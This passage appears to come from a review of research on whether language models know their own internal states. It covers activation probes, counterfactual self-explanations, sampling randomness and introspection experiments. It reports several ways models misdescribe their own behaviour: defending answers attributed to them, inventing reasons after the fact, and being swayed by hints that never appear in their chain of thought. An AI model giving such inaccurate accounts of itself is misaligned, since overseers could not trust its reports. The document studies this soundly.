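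*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stand by an earlier answer presented as its own, but much less so when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. A user who asks "why purple?" tells the model that purple was its answer, and may get a defence of purple regardless of how probable that answer was.

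### Do the activations contain the alternatives?

The model has no access to the random number used in sampling, but its network computes the probabilities, so its activations might contain more information about them than the text does. Zur and colleagues tested this for the outcome distribution, using Llama 3.2 3B and ten multiple-choice maths questions.

They first estimated the outcome distribution at each token by resampling. Then they trained a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at one token, to predict that distribution without resampling. Such a probe might succeed only because the reasoning so far reveals the likely outcome, so they trained another probe for comparison on the activations of Gemma-2 2B, a different model that read the same text. The errors are KL divergences, measured on tokens the probes hadn't seen in training. Both models' activations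 came from layer 8.

| Basis of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |
| Gemma's activations on Llama's text | 0.19 |
| always all the probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| always equal probabilities | 1.53 |

For scale, if there are two answers and one has a true share of 50%, predicting 72% for it gives an error of 0.11, and predicting 78% gives 0.19. Any capable reader could therefore get most of the probe's information from the text. Llama's own activations add something, but part of that advantage may come from Gemma being a smaller model that extracts less from the text. The test tokens also seem to come from the same solutions as the training tokens. Since the outcome distribution often barely changes for long stretches, this made prediction easier for both probes than it would be on a new question.

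Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer by changing its activations. In the problem about the book sold at a profit, this worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", but almost never worked afterwards. Across tokens, steering success correlated with how often the model would have reached that answer without steering (0.57). They interpret this as a link between steering and uncertainty, although strictly it shows that steering towards an answer works best while that answer is still likely.

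Later studies point the same way for decisions:

- *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that activations from before the first word of reasoning predict whether a model will use an external tool. Changing these activations could reverse the decision, whereas a change of similar size in an unrelated direction never did.
- Kortukov and colleagues found that activations partway through the reasoning carry a lot of information about the probabilities of later behaviour. The features that encode it differ from those that researchers usually manipulate to steer a model.
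- *U-Space* (2026) presents a way to read off several kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity, from the part of a model's activity that it can put into words. Pushing the activations towards ambiguity made the model lose confidence in what it was writing. The readings show which kinds of uncertainty are present, but not how much.

In most of these studies, researchers extract the information with their own tools. The model may be unable to use the same information when asked a question, so its explanations need a separate test.

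### Testing an explanation against behaviour

Counterfactual explanations are easy to check, because we can make the change that the model names and see whether its answer changes. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven open models on six sets of tasks:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It rewrites the question so that its own answer would become a given alternative.
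3. It answers the rewritten question. The explanation is *valid* if the answer is the one it was aiming for.

In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly works out that a box of sweets weighs 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer becomes 25, it changes the first amount of jelly beans from two pounds to three. It then answers the new problem with 26, but the correct answer is 22.

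The last step can take place in a new conversation or in the original one, which still contains the model's first answer and the target. The table gives the range across the seven models at temperature zero.

| Task | Valid, fresh conversation | Valid, old conversation |
|---|---|---|
| school maths | 0–13% | 17–86% |
| positive or negative film reviews | 42–99% | 32–100% |
| yes-or-no decisions about people | 33–90% | 9–90% |
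| whether one sentence follows from another | 23–91% | 29–98% |

On the maths problems, a Mistral model scored 0% in a fresh conversation and 86% in the old one, presumably because it had picked up the target number from the old conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) therefore treats a fresh conversation as essential for this kind of test.

The low maths scores are weak evidence about self-knowledge. To pass, a model must write a problem with a given answer and then solve it without writing out any steps, because the researchers asked for only the answer. Someone who is bad at mental arithmetic would also fail, however well they understood themselves. The film reviews are a fairer test, but an easy one. Swapping "terrible" for "great" would change almost any reader's verdict, so a model can pass by knowing how people judge reviews.

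Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid explanations more often than larger ones, but their results at temperature zero suggest the opposite. Across three model families and six tasks, the larger model did better than the small one in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in five. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also finds that larger models are better at naming changes that reverse their own decisions. When the researchers had models first identify the decisive parts of the text, the explanations used smaller edits and looked more like people's, but they predicted the models' behaviour less well.

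### When the answer is random

Beckers points out that this test is sound only for deterministic models. Suppose the hiring model rejects our applicant and outputs the explanation, "I would have said yes if she hadn't listed her languages." We remove the languages, run the model once, and get a yes.

A single yes after removing the languages proves very little, because the model returns a yes for the unchanged application 46% of the time. An explanation that cited a comma would pass the same test almost as often. A good explanation can also fail, because even if removing the languages raises the yes rate to 60%, a single rerun will still return a no 40% of the time.

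The target answer has probability $p$ with the original input and $q$ with the edited one. The explanation is informative only if $q$ is clearly larger than $p$, which a single rerun can't show. Both have to be estimated from many fresh runs. With 100 runs of each version, the difference of 14 percentage points has a standard error of 7 points, so it would barely stand out, but 500 runs of each would make it clear.

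Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also ran their tests at a temperature of 0.5, where most validity scores changed little. These scores come from testing many explanations once each, so they estimate the average of $q$ and leave out $p$. They also can't distinguish a model whose explanations all work half of the time from one whose explanations always work in half of the cases and never work in the rest.

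Beckers proposes his simple semantics as the baseline, which here gives a 60% chance of a yes, and points out that even the model itself has access to it. On that baseline, the applicant's model could correctly say only that it probably would have said yes, not that it "would have". If we assume stability instead, removing the languages would have turned only about a quarter of such rejections into a yes (0.14/0.54).

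Different claims need different comparisons:

| What the model says | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| "Without the languages, I would probably have said yes." | the yes rates with and without the languages, over many runs |
| "I would accept this application about half of the time." | the yes rate for the unchanged application |
| "I meant to say no." | the probability of "no" just before the model wrote it |
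| "Something made it a no this time." | the sampler's random number, which the model never received |

The explanation is itself a sampled output. If we ask the model twenty times, it may attribute its answer to the languages in eleven replies and to her seniority in nine, so testing one reply tells us little about how well the model explains itself. Asking the model to estimate how often it would say "yes" would also show how much the sampled answer affects its account. If it estimates 45% in a fresh conversation but 5% just after writing "no", it is adjusting its self-description to fit the result.

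### Self-knowledge or reconstruction?

All this may mean that models have limited but real knowledge of their own states. The best evidence since the placed-word experiment comes from G. and Lindsey, who gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The model answered, then had to report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer.

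The network stores a version of the request and uses it while writing. When the model had answered freely, the researchers replaced this stored version with the one from a specific request, such as "Describe haggis". The model then wrongly reported tampering in all eight subject areas, for at least one choice of timing. In the reverse experiment, they began the model's answer with "Haggis is", and the probability that it reported tampering was 56% to 99%, depending on the subject. Replacing the stored version with the one from the haggis request reduced this probability to below 1% in four of five areas and to 16% in the fifth.

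The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to run the check only when it has to report. It also didn't use the surprise signal described above in its report. A model can therefore detect that a word was unlikely without using that information when someone asks about the word.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention, but the swap replaces the request along with any intention. If a model has written about pizza and its memory now contains a request to describe haggis, that mismatch is good reason to suspect tampering, whether or not the model ever had a plan. The unaltered runs are harder to dismiss, because "Haggis is" fits a request to think of a food and the model still flagged it.

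The other reading is that models reconstruct a plausible account from the text, as an outside observer would. The reasons for "bread" and the defence of whichever secret option came up are clear examples. The hint that influenced answers without appearing in the chain of thought is also a reason for caution about models' explanations. A model can also recognise inserted text by its writing style. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences, with no false alarms, and that mismatched style was a main cue.

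Attempts to repeat Lindsey's work have mostly used the injected-thought test, with mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced it in large open models, but found that the models often detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what. They then guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters hardly ever detected an earlier injection by default. When given a document about how such detection might work, it detected 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false alarms. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) also describes the models' self-reports as narrow and sensitive to the prompt.

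Other experiments found weaker evidence of introspection. The blog post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure with a very large open model, and its author suspects that Anthropic's training explains the difference. *Introspection or confusion?* reproduces the effect in small models and attributes it to noise. *Introspection or entropy?* uses unrelated factual questions to check whether the disturbance from an injection makes a model say "yes" more often to anything. Its author concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

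A more general objection is *causal bypassing*, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) attributes to Morris and Plunkett. An intervention may cause a correct report without acting through the state the report describes. Morris and Plunkett consider the injected-thought test the strongest safeguard so far, because a vector for "bread" has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. The placed-word experiment lacks this protection, since Lindsey both injects "bread" and asks about it.

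*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the other objection. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned to report on their own activations. The paper shows that one can predict the correct reports from the input words alone, so a model doesn't need privileged access to its activations to succeed at the task.

The two readings are compatible if they apply to different parts of a reply. When a model says "That was an accident", the statement may depend on its earlier activations, at least in the strongest Claude models, while the reason it then gives can still be invented. To test for self-knowledge about ordinary sampled outputs, one could ask a model how likely its answers had been and compare its estimates with the recorded probabilities. A second model that sees only the transcript would make the same estimates. If it does just as well, the first model's accuracy can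 be explained without self-knowledge.
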